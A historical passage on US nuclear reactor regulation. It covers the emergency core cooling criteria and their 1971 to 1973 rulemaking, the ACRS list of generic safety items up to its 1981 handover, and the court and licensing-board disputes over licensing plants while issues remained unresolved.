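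The AEC tried to keep the results private and did not even tell the Joint Committee at first. Two of its members heard about the problem while visiting Idaho, and the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on 26 May. Critics then reversed the Bureau of the Budget's question and asked why the AEC was licensing plants if it still needed the research.

### The interim criteria and the Indian Point 2 board

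On 19 June 1971, before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC announced four interim criteria that took effect immediately. The federal appeals court decision *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1975) reprints them. A reactor's owner had to calculate the course of a loss-of-coolant accident and show that the cladding would stay at or below 2,300°F and that no more than 1 percent of it would react with water or steam. The calculation also had to show that the core would keep a shape that water could cool and its cladding would survive the sudden cooling, and that cooling would continue for as long as the radioactive material required.

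The AEC also told manufacturers to assume, in line with the semiscale tests, that all emergency water injected during blowdown would miss the core, a loss of between a quarter and a third of the supply. Some utilities would have to cut reactor power to meet the criteria, by an estimated 7 or 8 percent at the two Turkey Point units in Florida and 2 percent at Indian Point 2.

These restrictions were real, and the staff considered them cautious. But Walker concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons. More than fifty plant applications were under review, the Joint Committee was about to hold hearings on licensing delays, and licensing board members were due to meet that month. The agency wanted to give them something to rely on.

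The criteria soon drew doubts, some from the government's own experts. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety work at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff did not think the 2,300°F limit would prevent brittle cladding under all conditions. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 that had entered the Pilgrim licence case in Massachusetts, called the computer programs behind the criteria highly inadequate. The committee approved the criteria as "an interim solution only".

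In December 1971 the board considering an operating licence for Indian Point 2 announced that it did not have enough information to grant one, because of uncertainties about emergency cooling and the interim criteria. The committee had approved this plant five years earlier while withholding its general warning. The board would not accept the AEC's interim criteria for all plants on trust, and opponents at other plants could cite its decision.

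### One hearing for every plant

The AEC had already announced on 30 November that it would hold a national rulemaking hearing on the criteria (docket RM-50-1). In a rulemaking, an agency decides a question once for every plant the rule covers, and a licensing board then decides only whether the plant in front of it complies. The AEC could therefore remove the argument about emergency cooling from dozens of licence cases, if opponents accepted the rulemaking as a fair place to have it.

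The opponents had their own reasons to want a single hearing. Cherry (1971), a Chicago lawyer for several groups, wrote to the AEC that his clients had very few technical experts, who were busy with the same dispute at Point Beach, Pilgrim, Shoreham and Indian Point and could not prepare for a national hearing at the same time. He offered to drop challenges to the criteria from the licence cases, though his clients could still argue that a particular plant did not comply, or that a risk remained even if it did. In return he asked for something like a trial, with sworn witnesses, cross-examination, access to documents and a decision based on the record. He also insisted that the manufacturers take part, since otherwise his clients would attack each company's computer program in individual cases.

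The AEC granted much of this, but not the power to compel witnesses to appear. The law did not require the agency to hold an oral hearing for a rule, and the Supreme Court's later *Vermont Yankee* decision stopped lower courts from demanding extra procedures of this kind.

The AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) reports that by April 1973 the proceeding had lasted 122 hearing days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The seven main participants included Westinghouse, Babcock and Wilcox, Combustion Engineering, and the Consolidated National Intervenors, who represented the opposition groups. The staff presented thirteen witnesses to support its position, including five from Oak Ridge and seven from Aerojet Nuclear. It also made available two of its own members who had largely disagreed with its original position. The intervenors had more than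 fifty days to question the other participants' witnesses.

This was a lot of time for one question, but deciding it separately in each licence case would probably have taken longer. If fifty cases had each needed only twelve days of hearings on emergency cooling, the total would have been 600 days, and different boards might still have reached different answers.

The intervenors complained because the AEC and the hearing board refused to consider what might cause a loss-of-coolant accident or how likely one was. The staff defended the restriction by saying that the rule assumed an accident had already happened and concerned only whether the cooling system could control it. Anyone who wanted to raise the excluded subjects could do so in a licence case or petition for another rule. The restriction kept the hearing manageable, but it meant that a finding in favour of the criteria could not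 settle whether the plants were safe.

### The committee declines to testify

The intervenors wanted to question the members of the ACRS, who had worried about emergency cooling longer than almost anyone, but the committee refused. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, Siess (1972) told the AEC's chairman that the committee's advice should reach the public only as written consensus reports, and that neither members nor their staff should take part in person. The AEC agreed, but let the intervenors send written questions. They submitted 86, and the committee eventually answered 17 under oath.

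The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1972) answered frankly. It listed thirteen features of the approved computer models that experiments had not yet proved to be conservative, meaning likely to overstate the danger. They included the treatment of decay heat, the flow of water out of the break, the distribution of injected water and the loss of strength in the cladding. The committee agreed that the models used an arbitrary factor of 0.8 to relate the flow in the hottest channel to the average flow through the core. It also said that nobody had meaningfully measured the overall degree of conservatism, and that nobody could calculate the uncertainty of a result without knowing the uncertainty of its inputs.

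The committee nevertheless believed that owners could use the interim criteria without undue risk to the public if they chose suitable values for the unproven features. That may have been a sound engineering judgment, but the committee had just said that no formal calculation could support it. Collective written advice protects members from pressure and keeps one person's remarks from being mistaken for the view of the whole body. But because the members did not appear, the intervenors could not ask the people best placed to explain the judgment how they had reached it.

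### The final criteria of December 1973

The AEC issued its final rule on 28 December 1973. The rule kept three of the interim criteria with some rewording, lowered the temperature limit and added a limit on oxidation.

| Subject | Interim criteria, June 1971 | Final criteria, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F | 2,200°F |
| Oxidation at any point on the cladding | No separate limit | 17 percent of the original thickness |
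| Reaction of cladding with water or steam across the core | 1 percent of the cladding | Hydrogen equal to 1 percent of the cladding reacting |
| Shape of the core | Coolable, with cladding that survives quenching | Coolable |
| Long-term cooling | Required | Required |

*The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) traces the two main numbers through the hearing records. Both came largely from work by Hobson at Oak Ridge. He heated cladding tubes in steam, dropped them into water, cut them into short rings and crushed the rings to see whether they bent or broke. Steam turns the metal's surface to oxide and sends oxygen deeper into the wall, where it forms a second brittle layer. The remaining metal, called the beta layer, has to carry the load.

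**Peak temperature.** Hobson could predict how brittle a ring would be from the thickness of its layers if it had been heated to no more than 2,200°F. Rings heated to 2,400°F were far more brittle than those with a similar thickness of beta metal heated to lower temperatures, because hotter metal can dissolve more oxygen. The staff therefore proposed 2,200°F as the highest temperature at which layer thickness reliably predicted brittleness.

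**Local oxidation.** Hobson's rings lost all their ductility, the ability to bend without breaking, when the two brittle layers together took up about 44 percent of the original wall. That was the result at 275°F, roughly the temperature of the water as it refills the core. The staff turned this into a limit that engineers could calculate more easily, expressed as the share of the wall that would have become oxide if all the absorbed oxygen had gone into oxide. At a constant temperature this kind of oxidation follows a simple law:

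x² = Kt

where x is the thickness of metal consumed, t is time and K is a constant that rises steeply with temperature. Because x grows with the square root of time, a tube that reaches 17 percent after ten minutes will already have reached 8.5 percent after two and a half. The AEC chose 17 percent because several sets of experiments agreed with it when engineers used one particular formula for K, the Baker-Just equation. That equation tends to overestimate oxidation. With a more accurate equation, Hache and Chung point out, the same experiments would have led to a limit below 17 percent, so someone who improved the equation but kept the limit would make the rule weaker.

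In simpler tests, hot tubes had survived being suddenly soaked. The commissioners found those results encouraging but did not base the rule on them. In a real core, grids and neighbouring rods hold each tube and may pull on it as it cools, and the commissioners did not think anyone could calculate all of these forces. They decided that cladding that could still bend had the best chance of surviving forces nobody had predicted.

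**Hydrogen.** The 1 percent limit applies to the whole core, unlike the 17 percent limit, which applies to the worst point on any tube. It restricts how much hydrogen could burn or explode in the containment, and also the extra heat from the reaction.

The Ergen task force explained in 1967 that emergency cooling works only if the core stays in place and water can move through it. The commissioners kept a coolable core shape as a general objective, which covers damage that the numerical limits might miss, such as tubes that swell until they block the flow.

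Most of the hearing concerned the first few minutes after a break, but the commissioners considered long-term cooling equally important, because the core keeps producing decay heat long after water covers it again. The pumps must eventually reuse water that has collected at the bottom of the containment, and debris blocking the screens there later became a separate generic issue.

In Appendix K to the rule, the AEC also specified how owners must calculate the accident. The staff had proposed that models account explicitly for tubes that swell and burst, and that a more realistic calculation replace the factor of 0.8. The new oxidation limit resembled a limit based on both time and temperature that the committee, in its written answers, had asked the AEC to consider. So the hearing did more than ratify the interim criteria, although the AEC had let plants operate under them for two and a half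 years.

### *Nader v. NRC*

In 1973, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others asked a federal district court to halt twenty reactors at those plants, but the court ruled that they should have gone to the AEC first. They then asked the AEC to shut the reactors or reduce their power. When it refused, they took the case to the appeals court in Washington.

In February 1971 the AEC adopted General Design Criterion 35, which requires every light-water plant to have "abundant emergency core cooling". Nader and his colleagues argued that meeting the interim criteria did not guarantee effective cooling, and that the AEC had therefore never properly found that the plants met Criterion 35.

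The D.C. Circuit rejected this on 30 May 1975. It held that Criterion 35 stated a broad goal and that the interim criteria spelled out how to meet it. Both rested on the legal standard of "reasonable assurance" of safety, which does not require certainty. The judges also worried that if critical testimony in a rulemaking could force plants to close, an agency would put its existing decisions at risk every time it considered a stricter rule, and might stop considering stricter rules. They gave weight to the fact that Nader's group had not taken part in the rulemaking, and that most expert witnesses and the ACRS supported interim use of the criteria.

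The concern about discouraging stricter rules is strong, but the court considered whether the AEC had acted reasonably in letting the plants run while it finished the hearing. It did not decide for itself whether emergency cooling would work. The final criteria appeared only after the parties had submitted the case. Together with the rulemaking, the decision made it much harder to reopen the general question through a complaint about particular plants. Critics had to take part when the agency wrote the rule, or petition for a change later.

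In a 2005 notice, *Robert H. Leyse; Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*, the NRC refused to change the formulas for the reaction between cladding and steam. Leyse had argued that the formulas ignored the complicated flow of water and steam in a real accident.

### What LOFT showed, and the rule since then

Researchers carried out the first loss-of-coolant test on LOFT's nuclear core in December 1978 and another in May 1979. The emergency water reached the core in both. The cladding stayed below about 1,200°F, 1,000 degrees under the limit. This was much cooler than the licensing models predicted, partly because water wetted the fuel again during blowdown, an effect the models did not include. The programme ended in July 1985 with a test in which researchers deliberately let part of the core overheat until fuel melted. This was close to the experiment the AEC had first planned more than twenty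 years earlier.

These results counted strongly against the fear that emergency water would bypass a real core. They did not prove that every commercial system would work, because LOFT produced only about 50 megawatts of heat, compared with 2,255 for Dresden 3. Theos Thompson had warned in the 1960s that people might apply a few LOFT tests "across the board". Engineers mainly used the results to check the computer models, which they could then apply to larger plants with more confidence.

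In 1988 the NRC allowed owners to use realistic models instead of the deliberately pessimistic methods of Appendix K, if they also estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. The limits of 2,200°F and 17 percent did not change. The committee had asked for realistic calculations in its 1972 answers and had explained why the uncertainties had to be known.

Later experiments raised a problem with the 17 percent limit. Cladding absorbs hydrogen during years of use, and some parts can absorb more when a tube bursts in an accident. Hache and Chung found that the limit was adequate for fresh cladding with little hydrogen, but that cladding with more than about 700 parts per million of hydrogen could become brittle at lower levels of oxidation. Participants in the 1973 hearing had not appreciated this effect because Hobson had tested new tubes. NRC researchers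 retained 2,200°F as a necessary ceiling but called for data on how much hydrogen each type of cladding absorbs with use.

Turning this into a new rule was slow. Bill Ruland, an official in the agency's reactor office, told a meeting of the NRC (2008) that the staff had started revising the oxidation criteria a decade earlier. A national rule had spared the agency from arguing about the 17 percent oxidation limit at every plant, but it also meant that changing the limit in response to new evidence about old fuel required another national rulemaking.

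The 1973 limits were still in the regulations when the NRC proposed a much broader overhaul in July 2026. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency would let applicants propose alternatives to fixed numerical limits, including temperature limits, without seeking an exemption. It would also remove detailed references to loss-of-coolant analyses from the rule on what an application must contain. The NRC aimed to have a final version ready for the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Owners could still use the old numbers, but would have to justify any alternative they chose. The staff would again judge some of these questions one application at a time.

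## The committee's list of generic items, 1972 to 1981

The emergency cooling hearing dealt with one question for every plant. The committee had dozens of other questions that applied to many plants, and few of them had a comparable proceeding. The committee did not publish a list of them until the end of 1972.

### The standard paragraph

In its letters on individual plants, the committee usually included a paragraph about "other problems relating to large water reactors" that it and the staff had cited in earlier reports. The staff and the applicant were to deal with these problems "as suitable approaches are developed". The ACRS explained in December 1972 that the paragraph let it emphasise new or especially important problems without repeating all the old ones.

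A licensing board member who read the paragraph could not tell how many problems it covered, how serious they were, or which applied to the plant in the hearing. Finding out would have meant searching the committee's earlier letters, back to 1957. The more than 1,000 reports the committee wrote between 1957 and 1984 later filled six volumes (ACRS, 1985). The paragraph also set no deadline, so it would have been hard to show that an applicant had ignored it. The committee had a fair reason to be brief, since a letter that repeated forty old problems might have made a new one easy to miss. But the wording was useful only to people who already knew what it referred to, and opponents later challenged it in court.

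### The first list

On 18 December 1972 the committee's chairman, Chester Siess, sent the AEC a list of 47 generic items, of which 25 were resolved and 22 pending. For each resolved item, the committee named what had resolved it.

The committee considered 13 of the 25 items resolved by one or more of the AEC's safety guides, in which the staff described designs and methods it would accept. The guides' subjects included hydrogen after a loss-of-coolant accident, industrial sabotage, and the heavy flywheels on coolant pumps, which might burst and throw pieces. For other items, the committee relied on the ASME code. In its 1965 letter on Dresden 2, it had asked for an independent check of stress calculations and enough room for inspectors. By 1972 the code covered both subjects, and the committee marked them resolved for all plants. It closed an item on jet pumps because tests and operating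 experience at Dresden 2 and 3 had satisfied it. The committee and the staff had simply agreed that a plant should store seven days' fuel for the diesel generators that supply emergency power.

Some of the closing documents did not exist yet. Two items on vessel steel relied partly on regulations that the AEC had only proposed. Another item concerned the safety of running one reactor while builders worked on the one next to it. The committee marked this item resolved and promised that someone would write down the agreed position. It repeated the promise in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and by November 1977 it could cite documents.

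For each pending item, the committee added a line on what was missing. Resolving the item on thermal shock to pressure vessels required data on irradiated steel. For vibration and loose parts inside the vessel, early results from monitoring equipment looked promising, but more work might be needed before anyone decided whether to install it.

A few items seemed to need only a decision. One concerned recirculation pumps in boiling-water reactors. After a large pipe break, escaping water could spin a pump so fast that it broke apart. In 1972 the committee noted that reports on the problem were ready and that it and the staff had to decide. The item was still pending in 1979. In 1976 the committee had written that researchers were still testing scaled pumps and studying how reliably a device could disconnect the pump from its motor, which helps explain the delay.

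### What "resolved" meant

The committee called an item resolved when it and the AEC's licensing staff had reached "a specific conclusion or policy decision". The committee was then satisfied "in a generic sense", but improvements might still be worth investigating and perhaps making. Requirements could also differ between plants because of their sites or the dates of their construction permits, especially where they would mean a backfit.

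The definition therefore required the committee and the staff to agree on what to do, even if no plant owner had done it yet. This was practical because the committee could settle what new designs needed long before the staff had decided about each old plant, and hardly anything would have left the list if every item had stayed open until the last plant complied. But a reader who knew only the ordinary meaning of "resolved" would probably have assumed that plants no longer had the problem.

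In February 1974 the ACRS cautioned that resolution did not mean "that experience has been satisfactory". In April 1976 it replaced its definition and acknowledged that it had resolved some items "in an administrative sense", although technical evaluation and satisfactory implementation were not complete. It had resolved others, such as methods of finding leaks in the reactor's cooling system, in a narrow sense, with further improvements still desirable or other aspects of the problem still to investigate.

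The committee gave shutdown failure, in which control rods do not insert, as its example of an administrative resolution. Its consultant had raised the problem in 1969. The staff set out its position in a technical report in September 1973, and the committee marked the item resolved in February 1974.

Emergency cooling was a similar case. The committee divided the original item in 1974, after the AEC issued its final criteria. It marked the issue resolved for existing plants "as a general policy decision", while noting that detailed implementation "remains to be developed". It kept the issue pending for future plants because it wanted them to have more cooling capacity.

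Under a separate rule, the committee and the staff continued to weigh pending items plant by plant until they reached a generic resolution. Applicants still had to address the items on the list, but the AEC could license a plant before an item was resolved if the reviewers thought that plant acceptable. In November 1977 the ACRS explained that the staff reported on the relevant issues in its safety evaluation of each plant, and that the committee named the ones it considered relevant in its own letter. This was an improvement on the standard paragraph because a reader could now look up an item and see what was missing.

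### Seven reports in six years

The committee issued seven versions of the list. The figures for most of them come from the letters in the *Compilation*. The February 1977 figures come from the groupings in the next report, and the 1979 figures come from a memorandum by a committee staff engineer, Major (1980), in *Status of Generic Items*.

| Report | Closed since the last report | Added | Total resolved | Pending |
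|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, December 1972 | – | – | 25 | 22 |
| 2, February 1974 | 5 | 11 | 30 | 29 |
| 3, March 1975 | 7 | 5 | 37 | 27 |
| 4, April 1976 | 4 | 8 | 41 | 31 |
| 5, February 1977 | 4 | 2 | 45 | 30 |
| 6, November 1977 | 3 | 1 | 48 | 28 |
| 7, March 1979 | 4 | 0 | 52 | 25 |

After the first report, the committee closed 27 items and added 27. The number pending still rose from 22 to 25 because the committee sometimes closed only half of an item or divided a pending item into two. Ten of the original 22 were still at least partly pending in 1979, including thermal shock, fuel behaviour under abnormal conditions, and whether a strong earthquake should shut a reactor down automatically.

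These totals are a poor measure of safety because an item could be anything from a missing guide to a major research programme. The committee also closed items in very different ways. In 1975 it decided that large pressurised-water reactors did not need permanent detectors inside the core, because reviews had shown no clear need for continuous monitoring. In 1977 it accepted a staff memorandum as evidence that a dropped control rod in a boiling-water reactor would not have severe consequences.

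Other items made almost no progress. In June 1966 the committee had recommended a comprehensive review of every operating reactor every ten years. It added the subject to the list in 1974, and the item was still pending in 1979. The staff monitored operating plants continuously and asked their owners about new problems as they arose. The committee thought this was necessary but different from periodically reviewing the safety of the whole plant.

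The list was also incomplete by design. From 1975 the ACRS stated that the list included only items cited in the committee's own letters, and that the staff might have others. Each item was therefore tied to a concern the committee had put in writing, but neither body's list covered everything.

In the 1976 report, the committee listed nine items that the staff considered resolved but the committee did not, because the staff's positions lacked adequate documentation or the committee's approval. By November 1977 it had closed four of the nine and part of a fifth, each time citing a written staff document. The other four and the rest of the fifth were still pending in 1979. A second body with its own list could make the staff write down its reasons, though those reasons could still be wrong.

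### Descriptions and priorities

The early lists gave most pending items only a sentence or two, and readers asked what some of them covered. In 1976 the committee began to describe each one, often in a paragraph. The entry on turbine missiles, for example, became much clearer. These are heavy pieces of a large steam turbine's discs that might fly into the reactor building if the turbine burst. In 1972 the committee wrote only that sixteen years of turbine failures had been evaluated and a statistical analysis completed. In 1976 it divided the problem into the chances that the turbine would burst, that a piece would then hit an important structure, and that the piece would break through.

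The overall risk is the product of the three probabilities. The committee used a failure probability of about one in 10,000, based on past failures, although the industry predicted a much lower one. If one burst in ten sent a piece into an important structure and half of those pieces broke through, the overall risk would be one in 200,000. The figures for hitting and breaking through a structure are only illustrations, but they show where more information would help. Turning the turbine so that its discs did not face the reactor would lower the probability of a hit. Estimating the probability that a piece would break through required experiments with irregular pieces of metal, because most existing formulas did not apply to them.

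People had also started asking about particular plants and about priorities. NRC's index *ACRS 1977 Letter Reports* lists an October 1977 letter about an inquiry into the resolution of generic items at the Shearon Harris plant. In November, the committee answered requests for priorities in Report No. 6 by ranking its pending items on the staff's scale. The scale ran from A, for early attention, to D, for items not worth any staff time or money. Counting the parts of divided items separately, the committee put twelve in A, fourteen in B, six in C and none in D.

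The committee and the staff did not always agree. The committee gave emergency cooling for future plants an A, while the staff gave it a D. The committee gave a C to the way soil and buildings move together in an earthquake, while the staff gave it an A. Report No. 7 did not include priorities.

### Dividing common-mode failure

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail. The committee's entire 1972 entry on the subject was that "requirements for diverse components should be established". The idea was that different kinds of equipment would be less likely to fail in the same way.

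Designers normally relied on the single-failure criterion, under which a safety system must still work if any one part fails. Suppose a plant has two pumps and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if a shared cause also disables both once in 1,000 attempts, they fail together about eleven times as often. A third pump of the same kind, exposed to the same cause, would help little.

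In 1976 the committee renamed the item "non-random multiple failures". It thought people had come to use the old term only for identical parts in nearly identical conditions, and it was also worried about one failure setting off others in sequence, or a single fault disabling several parts at once. The broader name described the danger better but made the item harder to close. The committee wanted ways to detect and avoid such failures in every system important to safety, but designers do not knowingly include them, so no one could show that engineers had found them all.

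In November 1977 the committee therefore listed three parts separately: the systems that shut the reactor down, the alternating-current supplies, and the direct-current supplies. It said it might add others. Each part now matched at least one specific task in the staff's programme. The staff had ranked some of these tasks A, but had ranked its task on the general subject only C. An engineer could work on batteries or diesel generators without first defining every possible shared failure.

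Dividing the item did not resolve it quickly, and all three parts were still pending in 1979. The division also exposed an inconsistency in the list, where a subject could be resolved under one heading and pending under another. The committee matched the pending item on shutdown systems with the staff's task on shutdown failure, which it had listed as resolved since 1974. Emergency power was also on the resolved list, while two kinds of power supply were pending as possible sources of common-mode failure.

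### Another look at the resolved items

In December 1978 the committee's subcommittee on generic items met to review the list. Members of the public could make written or oral statements, according to ACRS's *Notice of Meeting* (1978). The committee issued Report No. 7 on 21 March 1979. One week later, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open, operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

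That September the committee went through the whole list again. Major's memorandum records its recommendations on the 52 resolved items. The committee thought 21 needed no action, and for one, on a type of stainless steel, it only wanted the staff to clarify a definition. It sent the other 30 to its subcommittees, fellows or consultants for another look.

The accident led to several of these. The guide that closed the item on hydrogen assumed that emergency cooling would stop the reaction between the cladding and steam, but at Three Mile Island the reaction continued and produced much more hydrogen. The committee had considered maintenance and inspection resolved because it thought the staff was paying enough attention to them, and the accident reopened that question as well.

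Other items had weaknesses unrelated to the accident. The first item on the 1972 list was whether emergency pumps would have enough water pressure at their intakes. The committee had closed it with the AEC's first safety guide, but in 1979 it asked a subcommittee to find out whether all plants complied. The committee had also marked fire protection resolved by early 1977, based partly on a regulatory guide, but the staff then suspended work on the guide because of the committee's concerns. In July 1980 a subcommittee was reviewing a new fire protection rule.

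Re-examining a resolved item did not always uncover a mistake. Zudans, a consultant, examined whether the concrete shield around the vessel could withstand a broken pipe. He found shortcomings in the analyses but judged the shield adequate. A committee fellow reported that most failures of one kind of relief valve had occurred during testing. The committee now wanted to review 30 items again, more than half of its resolved list, but this does not mean it had been mistaken about all of them.

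### The debate in 1980

Major wrote his memorandum for a meeting on 9 July 1980 about the future of the committee's list. Siess, who had signed the first list, proposed combining the committee's list with the staff's. The committee could then follow the staff's progress and review each resolution when it was ready, without having to produce its own reports. He also made suggestions in case his colleagues preferred a separate list.

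The two lists already overlapped heavily. In January 1978 the NRC had sent Congress a report on its programme for generic issues, with an appendix containing the committee's latest list and a cross-index to the staff's tasks. But the lists could differ on whether an issue was resolved. In Major's comparison, the staff's unresolved issues included shutdown failure, blocked intakes for emergency pumps, and the loss of all alternating current. The committee had marked the items he matched with these as resolved. Having two lists allowed one body to check the other, but it also meant that anyone could find an official document that listed a problem as resolved.

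Paul Shewmon, a metallurgist on the committee, had raised the question in a January 1980 letter titled "When Is An Unresolved Safety Issue Resolved?" The letter was about the toughness of vessel steel. The committee had two resolved items on that subject and a pending one on thermal shock, and the same staff task covered all three. Major thought the question applied to every item on the list.

The staff sometimes used a stricter test for calling an issue resolved. At a meeting under John Ahearne, who became the NRC's chairman after Three Mile Island, the staff told the Commission that three issues were completely resolved and implemented. For each one, it had set technical criteria, checked every plant, and confirmed that owners made any necessary changes. This test was much closer to the ordinary meaning of "resolved" than the committee's definition was, but few issues could pass it.

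After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC also moved money and people from its generic issues to an action plan based on the accident's lessons. Major warned that for the time being only issues the staff had formally classed as unresolved safety issues would receive any attention. An item that was only on the committee's list had little chance of progress, so members had a strong reason to get their concerns onto the staff's list.

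In ACRS's *New Unresolved Safety Issues* (1980), a letter of 12 August, the committee asked the staff to add the reliability of direct-current power to the unresolved safety issues, even though the staff might resolve it soon. The staff had been screening out issues on which it had a position or could develop one within six months. In a passage quoted in the staff's reply, the committee objected that a problem that may be resolved in six months will not necessarily be resolved by then. It thought that formally designating the problem as an unresolved safety issue might make a resolution more likely.

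### The handover in March 1981

The committee adopted Siess's main proposal on 17 March 1981. It wrote to the NRC's chairman that the staff's programme had become more formal, partly because a law required a plan for unresolved safety issues. It said a separate committee list was no longer worthwhile because the staff's list adequately covered the same items and the two sets of priorities were closely parallel. Staff members had agreed to the change at a meeting six days earlier.

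The case for one list was good because the staff had engineers, schedules and a budget, while the committee could only recommend. Applicants and licensing boards would also not have to reconcile two numbering systems or two meanings of "resolved". But the lists matched less closely than the letter suggested. In July 1980 Major had found no staff item for instruments to detect severe fuel damage, which the committee wanted to re-examine after Three Mile Island. He also recorded that the committee still gave emergency cooling for future plants an A and the staff gave it a D.

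The committee stopped citing generic items by number in its letters on construction permits and operating licences. It kept the right to suggest new issues, expected to review the staff's resolutions, and continued to advise on unresolved safety issues. When it later commented on the staff's priorities, it agreed with one ranking "for now" but planned to look at risk studies of individual plants, and might ask the staff to reopen the item if those studies showed something significant.

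## Licensing plants while generic issues stayed open: courts, boards and Congress

In April 1976 the committee had 31 generic items pending, and the NRC kept licensing plants they applied to. A licensing board could let a utility build a plant only if it found reasonable assurance that the plant could run without undue risk to the public. Opponents asked how a board could find that assurance while the agency's own experts were still studying questions such as whether a broken turbine might wreck safety equipment.

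There is a good case for making a utility wait for its licence until generic issues are resolved. A change costs least before construction starts, as Zion had shown, and a utility that already has its licence has little reason to speed up the research. The advocacy group Project on Government Oversight argued in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999) that reactors had run for years with known flaws, and that owners seldom made corrections quickly even after the NRC called an issue resolved. The committee's list gives this some support, since nearly half of its first pending items were still at least partly open in 1979.

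But the committee had added items as fast as it closed them, so a rule against licensing any plant with an open item would probably have stopped all licensing, even over minor items. It would also have given the committee and the staff a reason not to write down new concerns. Plants already running had many of the same problems, so refusing to license the next one would have left most of the existing risk in place.

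A regulator can also license a plant if someone explains why the open question can wait for that plant. Most of the legal disputes were about who had to give this explanation, and to whom.

### The Midland letter

In January 1969 Consumers Power applied to build two pressurised-water reactors at Midland, Michigan, across a river from a Dow Chemical plant that would buy some of the steam. The committee's 1970 letter on the plant covered about half a dozen design problems in five single-spaced pages. For example, the utility planned to remove hydrogen by venting the containment through filters some time after an accident. The committee wanted a method that would keep it at a safe level without venting, and asked to hear how the matter was settled.

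The letter ended with a version of the standard paragraph about "other problems" in earlier reports. The committee thought the utility could resolve all these items during construction.

The Saginaw Valley Nuclear Study Group, a local organization, could not tell which problems the committee meant in its letter or what it wanted done about them. The group submitted 337 written questions, asked for documents and tried to question committee members under oath. The licensing board refused. It had admitted the letter only to show that the committee had done the review the law required, and the AEC had already ruled in another case that opponents should not probe the reasoning of individual members.

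The federal appeals court in Washington ruled on the permits on 21 July 1976. Bazelon, in *Nelson Aeschliman et al. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976), wrote for the court that the letter did not meet the law's requirements. Congress had made the committee's reports public after the Fermi dispute so that people could learn about a reactor's hazards. A bare reference to earlier reports might be enough for the agency's experts, but a concerned citizen could not tell from it what other difficulties the design might have. The committee should at least have added a short explanation that a layman could understand and told readers which earlier reports to consult. The licensing board should have sent the letter back for these additions without being asked.

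The court rejected some of the group's requests. It agreed that the board could refuse to let opponents question members, because the committee worked somewhat like a judge and no member could speak for the whole. The committee also did not have to write detailed findings of fact, since a licensing board would hear the evidence afresh if someone disputed the committee's conclusions. The court's demand was modest, and the committee had begun to meet it three months before the ruling, when it started describing each pending item in its general list.

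Bazelon also faulted the agency for ignoring energy conservation as an alternative to the plant and for how it treated nuclear waste, so the court would have sent the case back even without the problem with the letter. Construction had started in 1970 under a special exemption and continued during the appeal. According to a later NRC account, the agency then told a licensing board to consider whether to suspend the permits while it dealt with the court's objections.

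### The Supreme Court's answer

On 3 April 1978, the Supreme Court reversed the ruling on the letter by a vote of 7 to 0. Rehnquist (1978), in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, wrote that the committee's main job was to give the agency technical advice and that informing the public was secondary. The public was entitled to know the committee's position on a reactor and the reasons for it, but the committee did not have to discuss every aspect of nuclear safety in every report.

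He also thought the committee had hidden nothing. Its earlier reports were in the agency's public document room, and it had compiled a list of its generic concerns soon after the licensing board's decision. He saw nothing in the law that allowed a court to demand a lay explanation of each concern. The plant had gone through years of review and more than two weeks of hearings. He wrote that it "borders on the Kafkaesque" to undo that work seven years after the application because one letter mentioned problems discussed elsewhere.

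The argument about the statute is strong. Congress had required the committee to publish its reports but had not specified how much they must explain, and judges who fill such gaps can always find something more that an agency should have written. The argument that the information was available is weaker, because the committee produced its list after the hearings had ended, too late to help anyone prepare for them. Many of the list's entries were also only a sentence long. Rehnquist pointed out that no member of the public had asked the board to return the letter, but Saginaw had asked hundreds of questions about the committee's work and had received no answers.

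Neither court decided whether the open problems should have prevented the permits. The judges disagreed about how much the committee had to explain, and after *Vermont Yankee* it was up to the NRC whether to require more explanation.

### River Bend and North Anna

The agency had already started to require more. Its Atomic Safety and Licensing Appeal Board, an internal panel that reviewed licensing boards' decisions, took up the question in the case of River Bend, a plant that Gulf States Utilities planned in Louisiana. The NRC dates the decision, ALAB-444, to 23 November 1977. The staff already covered generic issues in its safety evaluations, as the committee had noted eight days earlier, but the appeal board made this a requirement it could enforce.

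Bill Shields, a lawyer for the agency, explained River Bend and a later decision on the North Anna plant in Virginia to the commissioners in December 1978. According to the transcript in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Discussion of Sua Sponte Review Standards* (1978), he told them that a board should be able to read the safety evaluation and see whether the staff had properly examined each generic issue for the plant being licensed. The staff had to show that it had done so even if nobody had raised the issue at the hearing. So the staff became responsible for the explanation Bazelon had wanted from the committee, and the Supreme Court's decision a few months after River Bend did not remove that responsibility.

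The appeal board applied the requirement more strictly in the North Anna decision, ALAB-491, on 25 August 1978. It reviewed the whole record, including uncontested issues, and found that the staff's evaluation was sometimes too brief and in places only referred to another part of the record. After searching those other parts, the board was satisfied on every generic issue except turbine missiles.

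For that issue, the board asked the staff for "a full and detailed explanation" of why the plant could run in the meantime. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, which quoted the decision in a brief to the appeal board, the staff had to give the current status of the generic study and every measure at North Anna that made up for the missing answers. The board would then consider whether the staff's treatment of the issue was at least plausible and, if sound, enough to justify operation.

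This was a fairly low standard, because the staff did not have to prove it was right. The appeal board was not equipped to do the research itself, and a federal court had held in 1974 that licensing boards should mainly check the staff's and the applicant's work and settle disputes. But it was not enough to say that someone else was studying the problem.

The reasons the staff could give for licensing a plant with an open issue depended partly on how far along the plant was. For a construction permit, the staff could argue that the utility could fix the problem before the plant opened. Shields added that some problems would not affect a reactor until it had been running for some time. The committee had accepted this reason for the vessel cavity at Zion. For an operating licence, there was no construction time left, so the staff needed either a remedy for that plant, or temporary measures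 together with a reason to think the risk was low enough until the study ended.

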